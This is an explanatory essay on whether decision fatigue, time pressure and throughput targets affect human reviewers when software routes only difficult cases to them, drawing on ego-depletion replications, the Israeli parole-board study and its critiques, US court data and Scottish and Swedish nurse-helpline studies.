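# Decision fatigue and time pressure in review queues that hold only difficult cases

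## What changes when the easy cases leave the queue

A review queue is a list of cases waiting for a person to decide them, such as visa applications, flagged posts, breast scans or insurance claims. Traditionally, easy and hard cases arrive together in a mixed queue. Many organisations now use confidence-based routing, in which software decides the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to people. This leaves reviewers with a hard-case queue, where nearly every case is difficult. Their decisions could suffer if they tire from deciding, have too little time for each case, or are held by managers to targets that suited the old mix. Most of the evidence on these three problems comes from mixed queues, so applying it to hard-case queues requires some care.

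In an invented queue of 100 cases, 80 are easy and take a reviewer two minutes each, and 20 are hard and take 12 minutes each. Software is then added that decides 80 of the cases and passes 20 to the reviewer. Of those 20, 18 are hard and two are easy cases with some odd feature. The software decides the other two hard cases itself because it has high confidence in its answers, rightly or wrongly. The reviewer's work falls from 400 minutes, roughly a full day, to about 220, so the employer fills the rest of the day by raising the intake to about 180 cases.

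| | Mixed queue | Hard-case queue, same intake | Hard-case queue, full day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases the reviewer decides | 100 | 20 | about 36 |
| Hard cases among them | 20 | 18 | about 33 |
| Average handling time | 4 minutes | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Total time | 400 minutes | 220 minutes | 400 minutes |

When the easy cases leave the queue, the average handling time nearly triples, although no single case takes longer. Handling time here is all the time a reviewer spends on a case, including notes and look-ups. A throughput target (the number of cases an employer expects in an hour, a day or a year) based on the old average of four minutes no longer fits the work.

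*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) raised this concern about industrial plants and flight decks, where designers automated whatever they could and left the human operator the tasks they could not think how to automate. Bainbridge argued that this can leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support for doing them, and that removing the easy parts of a task can make the difficult parts harder. One reason is that the operator loses context. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to step in quickly, without that preparation, acts on minimum information.

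Only some of this applies to reviewers. Bainbridge's operators mostly watched a machine that seldom required intervention, and their skills declined, whereas a reviewer with 33 hard cases a day gets plenty of practice. But easy cases may help a reviewer in some of the ways that half hour helped the operator, since they regularly show the reviewer what an ordinary case looks like.

### Three kinds of hard

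A case can be hard for at least three reasons. It may take a long time to read, like a 300-page tax file in which every page is clear. The evidence may be weak or missing, as with a blurred scan or a birth certificate that nobody can trace. Or the rule may be unclear, as when reviewers agree on what a post contains but disagree on whether the policy on satire covers it.

Extra time helps a great deal with the 300-page case. It helps with weak evidence if the reviewer can use it to get better evidence, by phoning for the missing record or ordering another image, but not if they just look longer at the same blurred scan. It does little when the rule is unclear. An hour of thought mostly produces a more elaborate opinion, and the next reviewer may spend the same hour and reach the opposite conclusion. Someone with the authority to settle the rule needs to do so.

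Hard cases also differ in how much they tire people. Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026) point out in *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?* that a task can be difficult without being effortful, such as perceiving a degraded image. A queue of blurred scans could therefore produce many errors but not much exhaustion.

The kind of difficult case that reaches reviewers depends on the software. Software can handle long cases without much trouble, so it plausibly removes many that are long but clear along with the easy ones, and leaves people with cases where the evidence is thin or the rules are unclear. If so, a large share of the reviewers' queue consists of the cases that extra time helps least. This is a guess about typical systems, but any organisation could check it by reading a sample of the cases its software passes on.

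### Four causes that look alike

Decision fatigue is the proposed tendency to decide with less effort, or worse, after making many decisions. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, treat it as a special case of mental fatigue, the tiredness that follows any prolonged mental work. It is expected to make people choose the default more often, meaning the option that takes least effort or feels safest, such as refusing, referring onward or leaving things as they are. Before looking at their main data, Andersson and colleagues predicted that tired telephone nurses would each choose their own most common urgency rating more often, and that urgency ratings would rise because a high rating is safer. They chose not to predict whether calls would get shorter or longer, since a tired nurse might ask fewer questions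 or need more time for each one. If either result counted as evidence of fatigue, call length could not be used to test for it.

General mental fatigue should affect people even on tasks that require few decisions. In *Cognitive Fatigue Disrupts Explosive Performance and Vigilance in Trained Individuals*, a small experiment, half an hour of a demanding attention task slowed people's reactions and caused more lapses on a test of simple alertness.

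Cognitive load is the mental demand of everything a person is handling at one time. Unlike tiredness, it does not build up over a shift. A reviewer with seven half-finished cases open at nine in the morning is overloaded but still fresh. Time pressure means having less time for a case than the reviewer would otherwise take. The same person makes more errors when deciding the same kind of case faster, which is known as the speed-accuracy trade-off.

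| | Default decisions | Pace | Errors | When the trouble appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision fatigue | More | Could go either way | More | After a run of decisions; eases with a break |
| General mental fatigue | Probably more | Slower | More, especially lapses | After long mental work of any kind |
| Cognitive load | Probably more | Slower | More, especially forgotten details | Whenever much is open at once, at any hour |
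| Time pressure | More | Faster | More | From the first case, if the clock is tight |

The error column doesn't help tell these causes apart, and the defaults column helps only a little. The timing of refusals is more informative. If refusals are already high at the first case of the morning, tiredness is a poor explanation. If they rise through the afternoon, the reviewer may be tired, or may be hurrying after falling behind the day's target. Distinguishing the two requires a record of handling times.

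### Ego depletion and what is left of it

The idea of decision fatigue grew out of a theory about willpower. Baumeister, Bratslavsky, Muraven and Tice named the theory ego depletion in 1998, in homage to Freud, who thought of the self as made partly of energy (Baumeister and Vohs, 2016). They claimed that self-control draws on a limited resource that runs down with use, so someone who has just resisted a plate of biscuits should give up sooner on a hard puzzle. Later work extended the claim to choosing. *The long reach of self-control* (Baumeister, Vonasch and Sjåstad, 2020) describes depleted people as choosing more superficially, avoiding choices and growing passive, which closely resembles the default decision.

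An early meta-analysis pooled 198 comparisons and found a medium-sized effect. *Cognitive Reserve?* recounts that Carter and McCullough later found strong signs of publication bias (journals print positive results more readily than null ones). When they corrected for it, the effect vanished and even changed sign.

So researchers turned to large joint experiments with the analysis fixed in advance. In 2016 Hagger and Chatzisarantis reported one with 23 laboratories and about 2,140 participants. According to Discover Magazine, 22 of the 23 laboratories expected at least a small effect. The result was d = 0.04, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores. At 0.04, a randomly chosen depleted participant would do worse than a randomly chosen rested one about 51 times in 100, compared with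 50 by chance. *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) compares that figure with the fall in favourable rulings reported for Israeli parole boards, which is equivalent to d = 1.96.

Defenders of the theory objected to the tasks. In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, Baumeister complains that the organisers wanted a task that was quick to run on a computer, used a stripped-down version of it, and so never depleted their participants. This is a fair objection to a study of tiredness, but a dangerous one, because a theorist can use it to dismiss any null result.

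In the next big test, *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) addressed the objection by having specialists in depletion propose the tasks and the participating laboratories rate how well they would work. Some participants crossed out the letter "e" in a text under varying instructions and then tried unsolvable puzzles. Others wrote a story, with or without awkward restrictions, and then answered estimation questions that call for controlled thinking. Across 36 laboratories and 3,531 people, the effect was d = 0.06, which was not significant, and the data were four times more likely under no effect than under an effect of roughly the size the theory's supporters expected. The planned exclusions removed 30% of the participants, and with everyone included the effect was 0.08 and just about detectable. In an exploratory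 analysis, the effect was larger among people who reported more fatigue. Another joint study, *A multilab replication of the ego depletion effect*, found a small but significant effect of 0.10 across 12 laboratories and 1,775 people.

Defenders of ego depletion have since had a much better result, reported in *Revisiting Ego Depletion* (Dang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025). Participants spent 30 to 40 minutes on a tiring task in which they had to keep overriding the urge to look towards a cue. They then took a test in which they pressed a key for some signals and held back for others. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, the effect size was between 0.31 and 0.35 and barely varied between samples. If we again draw one person at random from each group, the depleted person does worse 59 or 60 times in 100.

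Not every recent experiment finds that exertion impairs later performance. In *Self-Control Following Prior Exertion* (Mlynski, Roth and colleagues, 2025), participants reported feeling depleted and their blood pressure confirmed that they had worked hard, but their later performance was unchanged. Baumeister calls such failures very rare. But the experiment had 172 people spread over four conditions, and Inzlicht estimates in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue* that detecting an effect of the size Dang and colleagues found takes about 320.

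Inzlicht, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the theory, accepts the 2025 result but interprets it differently. He thinks that if the effect takes 40 minutes of hard work to produce, it is ordinary mental fatigue, which psychologists have studied for over a century, and that it doesn't support the hundreds of older experiments that used tasks of five or ten minutes. This seems right, and the theory's defenders have partly moved towards the same view. *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), a review, describes people as conserving energy rather than exhausting it, and recommends longer and stronger tasks to make sure participants are fatigued.

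Both camps now agree that brief effort has little effect and that long, hard effort has some. For review queues, this agreement matters more than the dispute over the name. A reviewer's shift lasts hours, so the longer experiments are more relevant. However, those experiments measured people's ability to hold back a key press, and nobody can convert an effect of d = 0.3 on that task into a number of wrongly refused visas.

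### Effort as a cost

If mental work doesn't use up a limited resource, something else must explain why people slacken. In *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance*, Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013) propose that the mind weighs a task's benefits against its drawbacks, mainly having to forgo whatever else the same mental processes could be doing. People experience this weighing as the unpleasant feeling of effort. On this view, a tired reviewer can still read the file properly but is less willing to. Steward and Chib found a similar pattern in *The Neurobiology of Cognitive Fatigue and Its Influence on Effort-Based Choice*, where people more often passed up larger rewards that required more effort after fatiguing mental work.

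Andersson and colleagues take a version of this from economics called rational inattention. The decision-maker pays for information with effort, and stops when more of it would cost more than it is worth. For a choice between approving and refusing, the theory gives

P(approve) = p·e^(v/c) / (p·e^(v/c) + 1 − p)

where p is the share of cases the reviewer normally approves, v is how much better approval would be in this particular case, and c is the cost of information. Suppose a reviewer normally approves 30% of cases and now meets one that deserves approval, with v = 2. At c = 1 the chance of approval is 76%. If tiredness doubles the cost, it drops to 54%. Double it again and it is 41%, most of the way back to the habitual 30%. (In the full theory p shifts with c as well; holding it still keeps the sum short.) The reviewer has lost no ability at any point, and simply looks less and leans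 more on habit. A manager who made information dearer by cutting the time for each case could produce much the same slide, which is why a rise in default decisions is not, by itself, proof of fatigue.

The opportunity-cost account also has a problem. Otto and colleagues test it on a memory task in which people watch a stream of letters and judge whether each one matches the letter two places back or, in a harder version, three. The three-back version feels worse, and people will give up money or even accept pain to avoid the hardest levels. But if the cost of the task is the daydreaming people give up, and a daydream is worth the same either way, both versions should feel alike. The account can explain the difference if the easier version leaves more attention free to wander, but Otto and colleagues suspect that a theory this adjustable explains too much. If that explanation holds, it suggests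 that easy cases left reviewers a little room to think about something else.

In *Computational signatures of exertion and rest underlie moment-to-moment dynamics of subjective perceptions*, people's ratings of their own fatigue rose with the effort they had just exerted, not simply with time on the task, and rest periods of the same length did not raise them. The paper recommends trying the method on cognitive tasks, so applying the finding to file review is speculative. In the invented queue, routing cuts the reviewer's decisions from 100 a day to 36 but raises the number of hard cases from 20 to 33, with hardly an easy one in between. The reviewer would be less tired after routing if fatigue followed the number of decisions, but could be more tired if it followed exertion.

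## The Israeli parole boards

The best-known evidence for decision fatigue comes from Israeli parole boards. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) found that judges granted about 65% of parole requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. The rate returned to about 65% after a food break. People call this the hungry judge effect, and legal writers often cite it as a reason to bring software into courts. But at least part of the fall may have a more ordinary explanation, which could apply to almost any review queue.

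The study covers 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days over ten months. The judges had more than 22 years' experience on average, and their two boards handled about 40% of the country's parole requests. Each judge sat with a criminologist and a social worker, who advised. Each day's list had 14 to 35 cases, at about six minutes each, and a late-morning snack and a lunch break split it into three sessions. The queue was mixed, with most prisoners asking for parole and the rest for a change to the terms of their parole or imprisonment, such as a move to another prison.

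Out of every 100 requests, the judges granted 36, refused 33 outright and postponed 31, usually for about a month. Danziger and colleagues counted a postponement as a refusal because nothing changes for the prisoner in the meantime, so they put the refusal rate at 64%.

### The case for tired judges

To check whether approvals fell because weaker cases came later, Danziger and colleagues controlled for each judge's general leniency and for the prisoner's offence, earlier prison terms, months served, sex and ethnicity, and whether a rehabilitation programme was available. The effect of position in the session remained. They also compared men who had a rehabilitation programme and no earlier imprisonment. Depending on how long the men had served, 52% to 63% succeeded in the first three places of a session, and 9% to 27% in the last three.

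These controls cover only what is in the file, so the argument also depends on the order of cases being effectively random. Danziger and colleagues gave several reasons to think it was. The order depended almost entirely on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived. Lawyers waited where they could not follow the proceedings and left by a different door, so they could not learn that an early place was an advantage. The judge chose when to take a break, but knew nothing about the next case until the prisoner appeared and a clerk read out the details. When the researchers later surveyed lawyers and board members, neither group knew of the pattern.

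To link the pattern to tiredness, the researchers needed evidence that refusing takes less effort than approving. Refusals took 5.21 minutes on average and approvals 7.37. Written verdicts averaged about 47 words for refusals and 90 for approvals. On this interpretation, refusal is the default decision, and judges choose it more often as a session goes on.

The researchers were fairly cautious in their conclusions. They had no measure of the judges' mental state and could not separate the effect of food from that of rest or a better mood. The number of cases heard predicted refusals better than the number of minutes worked. This suggests that deciding is what tires people, but the evidence is weak because the two measures are closely correlated (0.72).

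### Who went last

In *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* (2011), Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard challenged the claim about case order. They interviewed three lawyers, a parole judge and five prison and court staff, and concluded that the order was not random. Boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually went last within each session. In the data that Weinshall-Margel and Shapard examined, prisoners without a lawyer made up about a third of cases and succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with one. A lawyer with several clients might also have put the strongest case first.

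These figures give a rough limit on how much of the pattern legal representation can explain. If every session opened with only represented prisoners and closed with only unrepresented ones, approvals would fall from 35% to 15% even if the judges never got tired. That would be a serious distortion, but the drop is 20 percentage points, and Danziger and colleagues reported one of about 65. Legal representation can't account for the whole pattern unless the order also favoured strong cases in some other way.

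In a published reply, Danziger and colleagues added legal representation to their controls and reported that the downward trend remained. They also said that the order of cases did not depend on the prison, and that too few lawyers had several clients on the same day to affect the result. The reply is weaker than it sounds, because they had the prison of origin for only five of the 50 days and, as Glöckner points out, did not say whether the trend was still as steep. He doubts that it was. He adds that controlling for a factor measured in rough categories, such as the seriousness of the offence, removes only part of its influence.

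### A simulated judge who never tires

Glöckner's main criticism does not require any bias in the order of cases. It starts from the two-minute gap between approvals and refusals, which Danziger and colleagues had offered as evidence for their own account. He simulated a judge who never tires and never makes a mistake, and looked at what the records would show:

1. Generate 10,000 cases in random order. In 36% of them the right answer is approval, as in the real records, and in 64% it is refusal.
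2. Give each case a length. Approvals average 7.37 minutes and refusals 5.21, with a standard deviation of two minutes in both groups.
3. Let the judge take the cases in order, with 60 minutes for each session.
4. If the next case would run past the hour, end the session there and make that case the first one after the break.
5. Calculate the approval rate for all the first cases, all the second cases, and so on.

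The approval rate starts at about 45% and drops towards zero late in the session, although the judge has decided every case correctly. To see why, take the moment when five minutes remain. Only 12% of approvals are short enough to fit, compared with 46% of refusals. Of 100 cases that might come next, 36 are approvals and 64 are refusals, so the ones that fit are

- 36 × 0.12 = 4.3 approvals
- 64 × 0.46 = 29.4 refusals

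Approvals therefore make up 4.3 out of 33.7, or about 13%, of the cases the judge can still hear. The same calculation for other times, with the same averages and spread, gives the following results.

| Minutes left in the session | Approvals that fit | Refusals that fit | Approval rate among cases that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| 10 | 91% | 99% | 34% |
| 7 | 43% | 81% | 23% |
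| 5 | 12% | 46% | 13% |
| 3 | 1% | 13% | 6% |

This is selective dropout, a false trend that appears because some kinds of case are less likely to be observed late in a session. The judge has postponed the missing approvals until after the break rather than refusing them.

The same mechanism produces a rebound. A long case is more likely than a short one to be the case that would overrun, roughly in proportion to its length. Weighting each group by its average length gives

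(0.36 × 7.37) / (0.36 × 7.37 + 0.64 × 5.21) = 44%

so about 44% of the cases held over are approvals, well above the normal 36%. That is close to the rate at which Glöckner's simulated sessions begin.

The judge needs to guess only whether the next case will be quick, not how it will end. The real judges supposedly knew nothing about the next case, but the thickness of the file, the kind of request or the presence of a lawyer might be enough for that guess. Still, Glöckner accepts that this foresight is a strong assumption, and he ran another version in which the judge has none and stops after whichever case passes the time limit. The false trend then disappears, because whether the judge reaches an eighth case depends on how long the first seven took rather than on the eighth case itself.

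A drop of roughly 15 percentage points reappeared when Glöckner added two features of the original study to his simulation. One was a slight tendency for similar rulings to follow each other. The other was that Danziger and colleagues left the last 5% of the data from each session out of their graph, because few sessions were very long and they wanted to avoid plotting tiny samples. In the simulation, this cut tends to remove the case during which time ran out, which is usually long and therefore more often an approval.

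Glöckner estimates that time management could account for a drop of 15 to 45 points, depending on how much the judges could foresee. The rest of the drop needs another explanation. His simulated sessions start at a 45% approval rate, not 65%, and he has particular trouble explaining the high rate first thing in the morning, since judges are unlikely to have held many cases over to another day. His account also concerns a case's place in the order, so it does not easily explain why approvals also fell with minutes worked.

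### Is the drop too big to be tiredness?

The size of the drop is another reason for doubt. A fall from 65% to 5% cuts the odds of approval from 1.86 to 0.053, a factor of 35. A standard conversion (the natural logarithm of 35, divided by 1.81) gives the d of 1.96 mentioned earlier, far larger than the effects found in the large ego depletion experiments. With a d of 1.96, if we drew one ruling from the start of a session and one from the end, the judge would have been more inclined to approve in the earlier one about 92 times in 100. The psychologist Daniel Lakens argues that if hunger affected people this strongly, it would severely disrupt daily life shortly before noon, and people would notice without a study.

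This is a good argument against tiredness as the only cause, but it doesn't rule tiredness out, because a modest effect of tiredness could combine with the effects of the lawyers and the time management to produce a very large drop.

Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019), in *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion*, accepted that the order was random and used the original data to test whether the pattern fits the theory that Danziger and colleagues had proposed. If approving drains a judge more than refusing, a judge who has granted five of the last eight requests should be more depleted than one who has granted two of eight, and less likely to grant the next. They found the opposite: with the number of cases held constant, each earlier approval in the session raised the odds of another by about 43%. Each additional case heard lowered the odds of approval by about 34%.

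Danziger and colleagues had noticed this too. They included the share of earlier approvals in their analysis to check whether judges were working to a daily quota, and found that judges who had approved a larger share so far were more likely to approve the next request. They took this as evidence against a quota but did not discuss what it meant for depletion.

The result is less decisive than it looks, because pooling judges whose decisions change differently over a session can make approvals seem to lead to more approvals. When Daljord and colleagues let each judge follow a separate pattern, the average effect of earlier approvals fell by about half, and it was clearly positive for only two of the eight judges. Only one judge arguably matched the theory in full, with approvals that fell over a session, recovered after breaks and were less likely after earlier approvals. Two showed no clear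 fall or recovery.

This counts against the idea that approvals in particular use up a judge's willpower. Ordinary mental fatigue remains a possible explanation, as Daljord and colleagues acknowledge, since hearing cases may be tiring whichever way they end. But that broader explanation rules out very little. A tired judge might rely more on first impressions, which could push approvals down or up.

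### New cases from the same boards

Two of the original researchers later returned to the parole boards with new colleagues and newly collected files. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) analysed 804 parole requests that judges heard on 82 days in 2005, 2006 and 2008. The approval rate again fell the further a case was from the last break, but only from about 60% to around 30%, roughly half the original drop. Meier and colleagues suggest that part of the difference comes from keeping the last cases of each session in the data, which fits Glöckner's complaint about leaving them out.

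They also tested the earlier criticisms. Of the 12 characteristics they checked, 11 did not vary with a prisoner's place in the order. The exception was legal representation, so Weinshall-Margel and Shapard were right that prisoners without lawyers tended to come later. Prisoners in the first three places were 17 percentage points more likely to have a lawyer than later prisoners, and prisoners with a lawyer were 18 points more likely to get parole. Multiplying the two gives a difference of about three points, a small part of the decline.

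The tests of time management are more mixed. If it produced the whole trend, the trend should nearly vanish without the last few cases of each session. Meier and colleagues removed the last three and found a smaller but still sizeable decline. Removing all cases from the last five minutes, except first cases, made little difference. They also found no tendency for later cases to be shorter, but this check is weak. They estimated that cases got longer by 0.04 minutes with each place in the order, with a standard error of 0.16, so their data are also compatible with cases getting shorter by a quarter of a minute per place. Over ten cases that would come to two and a half minutes, more than the difference in length between approvals and refusals in the original study.

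A moderate decline therefore seems to be real, and neither lawyers nor time management obviously explains all of it. Meier and colleagues list mental fatigue, hunger and mood as possible causes, but they do not claim to know the cause. They mainly studied how parole affects reoffending.

A fall in approvals does not show that the later decisions were worse, because the judges might have been too generous in the morning. Meier and colleagues found that prisoners were about one percentage point more likely to return to prison for each place further down the order, and they attribute this to the extra refusals. If they are right, the late refusals did harm. But if the prisoners heard later were riskier in ways the files do not record, that would also produce more refusals and more returns to prison. They also estimate that parole cuts a borderline prisoner's chance of returning by 64 percentage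 points, but this estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error of 26.

### Other courts

*Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue* (Shroff and Vamvourellis, 2022) is a much larger study, covering 96,318 arraignments in a US city court. At an arraignment, a judge decides whether to release someone before trial or to set conditions such as bail. Forty-one judges heard the cases between 2010 and 2015. Breaks had fixed times, with lunch at 1 p.m. for the day shift and dinner at 9:15 p.m. for the evening shift, and defendants generally came up in the order of their arrest, so judges had little opportunity to end a session early and save a long case for later.

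The raw release rate fell by almost 20 percentage points between 9 and 11 a.m. Much of that fall occurred because the defendants who appeared later differed in their charges and other respects. After adjusting for these differences, Shroff and Vamvourellis estimated a drop of about six points between 10 a.m. and 1 p.m., and another of about six between 6 p.m. and 9:15 p.m. In the sessions after lunch and after dinner, the rate was flat.

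They found no rebound after meals either. The release rate rose by 0.5 points between the half-hour before lunch and the half-hour after it, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 3. The dinner comparison was similar but less reliable, because some judges seem to have worked through the break. With this many hearings, a recovery as large as the Israeli one would have been easy to detect. Judges were also no more likely to go along with the prosecutor's request late in a session, which might have been the easy option when tired. A six-point decline is compatible with some fatigue, but it is odd that fatigue would appear only in the first half of a shift.

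These records exclude cases that ended at the hearing, through dismissal or a guilty plea, and tiredness could have affected those. *The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior* (Hemrajani and Hobert, 2024) studied dismissals directly, using every traffic case heard in Pulaski County, Arkansas, in 2019 and 2020. In arraignments, judges were less likely to dismiss charges at the end of a court session than at the beginning, but trials showed no such pattern. If trials are the more demanding hearings, the decline appeared only in the more routine work, which is mildly reassuring for queues of hard cases. Case order or the time a dismissal takes could also explain the decline.

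Order can affect decisions even when nobody has had time to get tired. Plonsky and several colleagues studied asylum judges who decided no more than five cases a day. Meier and colleagues report that these judges were less likely to grant asylum to the earlier applicants, which is the reverse of the Israeli pattern. Plonsky, Steiner and colleagues (2019) called their working paper on such effects *Best to Be Last*. Their later explanation, in *Motivational Drivers for Serial Position Effects*, is that people who make a series of decisions want to be consistent, or at least to look consistent. To hide inconsistencies, they may increasingly favour the side more likely to have a decision examined. For instance, an asylum judge might worry that a refused applicant will appeal and point to a similar applicant who succeeded.

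Decision-makers also seem to overcorrect for their own streaks. Daljord and colleagues cite Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), who found that asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires were all less likely to repeat the decision they had just made. This resembles the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a coin is due to land tails after a run of heads. All of these order effects can occur without fatigue, so random case order isn't enough to show that fatigue caused a trend over a session.

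### Approval rates in a review queue

The parole judges spent six minutes on a case and saw easy and hard cases together, so we can't use their approval rates to estimate how much a reviewer will tire over a day of hard cases at 11 minutes each. The problem of selective dropout applies much better to a queue of hard cases, because it depends only on how long cases take and when people stop.

In the invented queue from the previous section, a reviewer with five minutes left before lunch can fit in a two-minute easy case but not a 12-minute hard one, so before routing, the end of each session tends to fill with easy cases. After routing, hardly any cases fit into five minutes, so the reviewer can stop early, run late or hurry. Hurrying would make decisions worse, but the cause would be time pressure rather than fatigue, so a longer lunch would not fix it.

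Selective dropout can also continue among the hard cases if approvals take longer than refusals. Routing might widen that gap, because software that approves all the straightforward applications leaves people with the approvals that need the most justification, while some refusals may still require only noting a missing document and sending a standard letter. This is speculative, but an organisation could check it by comparing handling times for each outcome before and after it introduced the software.

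A throughput target can have the same effect as a lunch break. A reviewer who is two cases short of the target at half past four has a good reason to pick the two thinnest files. If thin files are mostly refusals, the approval rate will fall every afternoon even if each decision is right. The reviewer will also seem to be speeding up, which a manager could easily mistake for carelessness.

So when one outcome takes longer than the other, a falling approval rate does not show fatigue. To test for fatigue, an organisation should have reviewers take the next case whatever its length, and should count any case they put off at the position where they first saw it. If only old records are available, it can compare approval rates at the positions that nearly every session reaches, leaving out the first, which may be a long case held over from before the break. If approvals still fall, a fresh reviewer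 can decide a random sample of early and late cases without seeing the original decisions. More disagreement over the late cases would be much better evidence than the falling approval rate that decisions had deteriorated.

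## Nurses on telephone helplines in Scotland and Sweden

Telephone helplines avoid much of the trouble with the parole data. Nurses take the next call in line without knowing who is calling or why, so nobody can save a long case for after lunch. Two research groups looked for decision fatigue among nurses doing almost the same job and reached opposite conclusions. In Scotland, nurses became more cautious the longer they worked without a break. In Sweden, a larger and more carefully planned study found no sign of decision fatigue. But the Scottish nurses showed no effect over whole shifts either, so the findings differ mainly on what happens around a break.

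### More caution before a break

In *Clinical decisions and time since rest break*, Allan, Johnston and colleagues (2019) studied NHS 24, a national helpline whose nurses ask callers about their symptoms and decide what care they need and how soon. The data came from a stress study conducted between 2008 and 2010 and covered 150 nurses on two ordinary shifts each. Allan and colleagues excluded 95 calls that ended without a decision and 1,282 outgoing calls, which nurses knew in advance were unlikely to be urgent, leaving 3,948 incoming calls.

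They counted a decision as cautious if the nurse arranged for the caller to get urgent attention from another health professional within 12 hours. This is the safest choice for the patient and arguably the easiest for the nurse, who doesn't have to explain how to manage the problem at home and can hand over responsibility. Nurses chose it in 78% of calls, usually by sending the caller to a GP.

The researchers treated any gap of at least 15 minutes between calls as a break. On average, nurses worked for a little over two hours between breaks and took four or five incoming calls in that time. Each additional call since the last break raised the odds of a cautious decision by 5.5% (95% confidence interval 2.2% to 8.8%), and each additional hour raised them by 20.5% (9.1% to 33.2%). Over an average stretch between breaks, the odds rose by 49%, but the estimated chance of a cautious decision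 rose only from 75.4% to 82.0%. If the rise is steady, it adds about three urgent referrals per 100 calls, or roughly one for every two shifts a nurse works.

Workload over the whole shift made no detectable difference. The odds of a cautious decision rose by 0.6% for each call since the start of the shift (−1.2% to 2.3%) and fell by 0.8% for each hour (−5.8% to 4.5%). This fits the theory Allan and colleagues were testing, that breaks let people recover, and they concluded that frequent short breaks would help more than shorter shifts. They had no information about what callers said, so they could not tell whether the extra referrals before breaks wasted appointments or caught problems that the same nurses would have missed an hour earlier.

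### A plan fixed before the data

The Swedish study, by Andersson and colleagues, used records from a similar service called 1177 direct. Two of the team had previously reported a strong effect in surgeons at an orthopaedic clinic, who scheduled operations for about 40% of the first patients in a half-day session and 20% of the last. The team assumed that published effects were too large, so they designed the new study to detect an effect half as large (d = 0.2).

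Their main concern was how much freedom researchers have when they analyse records like these. Researchers can measure fatigue by time of day, number of calls or time since a break, and then test whether it affects urgency ratings, call lengths or requests for advice. With so many combinations, some trend is likely to appear by chance, and it is usually easy to explain why tired people would behave that way.

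Preregistration limits this freedom by having researchers fix their hypotheses and analysis before they see the data. Andersson and colleagues used a strict version called a registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees in principle to publish the study before anyone knows the results. They first explored 203,100 earlier calls to find good comparisons and wrote exact rules for selecting calls. The team got access to 231,076 new calls from 174 nurses only after the journal accepted the plan in May 2024.

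Julia Allan, who had led the Scottish study, was one of the two reviewers. Communications Psychology's *Peer Review File* contains her objections and the team's replies. In the first draft, Andersson and colleagues predicted that tired nurses' ratings would move towards each nurse's usual rating and also towards both ends of the urgency scale. Allan pointed out that these two predictions mostly contradict each other, and the team replaced the second with a prediction that ratings would rise overall. They also dropped a prediction about call length after both reviewers objected.

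Calls were slightly longer before a break than after it (d = 0.05), but slightly shorter at the end of a shift than at the start (d = −0.05). Both differences were statistically distinguishable from zero, so without a fixed analysis plan, a researcher could have reported either one as evidence of fatigue.

### Two comparisons in Sweden

One comparison used the early afternoon, when shifts overlap. Nurses near the end of a morning shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken 25.6 calls, while nurses who had just started an afternoon shift had worked for 0.6 hours and taken 4.2. Both groups answered the same line at the same time of day, and the same pool of staff worked both kinds of shift. Allan objected that some of the supposedly fresh nurses could be hours into their shift by late afternoon. The team replied that this was rare, as the averages suggest.

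The other comparison was between calls before and after a break. To make sure that nurses had been working hard, Andersson and colleagues used only sequences with at least five calls on each side of the break and no more than five minutes between calls.

They measured whether a nurse gave their personal default, which is the urgency rating that nurse most often gave for that type of complaint, such as chest pain. They also measured the urgency rating, from 0 (the patient can wait) to 4 (the patient needs attention immediately). In the table, an odds ratio above 1 or a d above 0 means more defaults or higher urgency, as decision fatigue predicts.

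| Comparison | Outcome | Calls | Effect (95% interval) | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of shift against start | Personal default | 6,158 | Odds ratio 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) | 67 |
| End of shift against start | Urgency rating | 9,648 | d = 0.050 (−0.002 to 0.102) | 22 |
| Before a break against after | Personal default | 2,779 | Odds ratio 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) | 26 |
| Before a break against after | Urgency rating | 3,794 | d = −0.041 (−0.103 to 0.020) | 48 |

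A Bayes factor is how many times more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under another. All four Bayes factors here are above 22 in favour of no effect, and the team had set 10 as its threshold for conclusive evidence. The team concluded that it had found no evidence for decision fatigue.

The Bayes factors overstate the case against fatigue, though, at least for urgency at the end of a shift. To calculate one, researchers have to specify how large an effect they would expect if fatigue were real. Andersson and colleagues chose a very wide bell curve, with a standard deviation of 10 rating points. The scale is only four points long, so more than two-thirds of that curve covers impossible changes. Predictions from the fatigue hypothesis are therefore poor, which makes the hypothesis of no effect look good by comparison.

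A curve with a standard deviation of 0.28 points would match the effect the study aimed to detect (d = 0.2). With that curve, a rough recalculation from the published estimate gives a Bayes factor of about 1.4 in favour of fatigue, which is hardly evidence either way. The same recalculation for the other tests still favours no effect, by about 2 to 1 for the personal default at the end of a shift and by more than 10 to 1 for both outcomes around breaks.

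The intervals are more informative than the Bayes factors. Both intervals for urgency exclude an effect of d = 0.2. If fatigue changed these ratings at all, the effect was much smaller than the one the team had set out to detect.

### Why the studies disagree about breaks

Sample size does not explain the disagreement between the Scottish and Swedish studies. The Swedish comparison of urgency before and after breaks used 3,794 calls from 75 nurses, and the Scottish analysis used 3,948 calls from 150 nurses, although the Swedish study's headline numbers are often more than 50 times larger.

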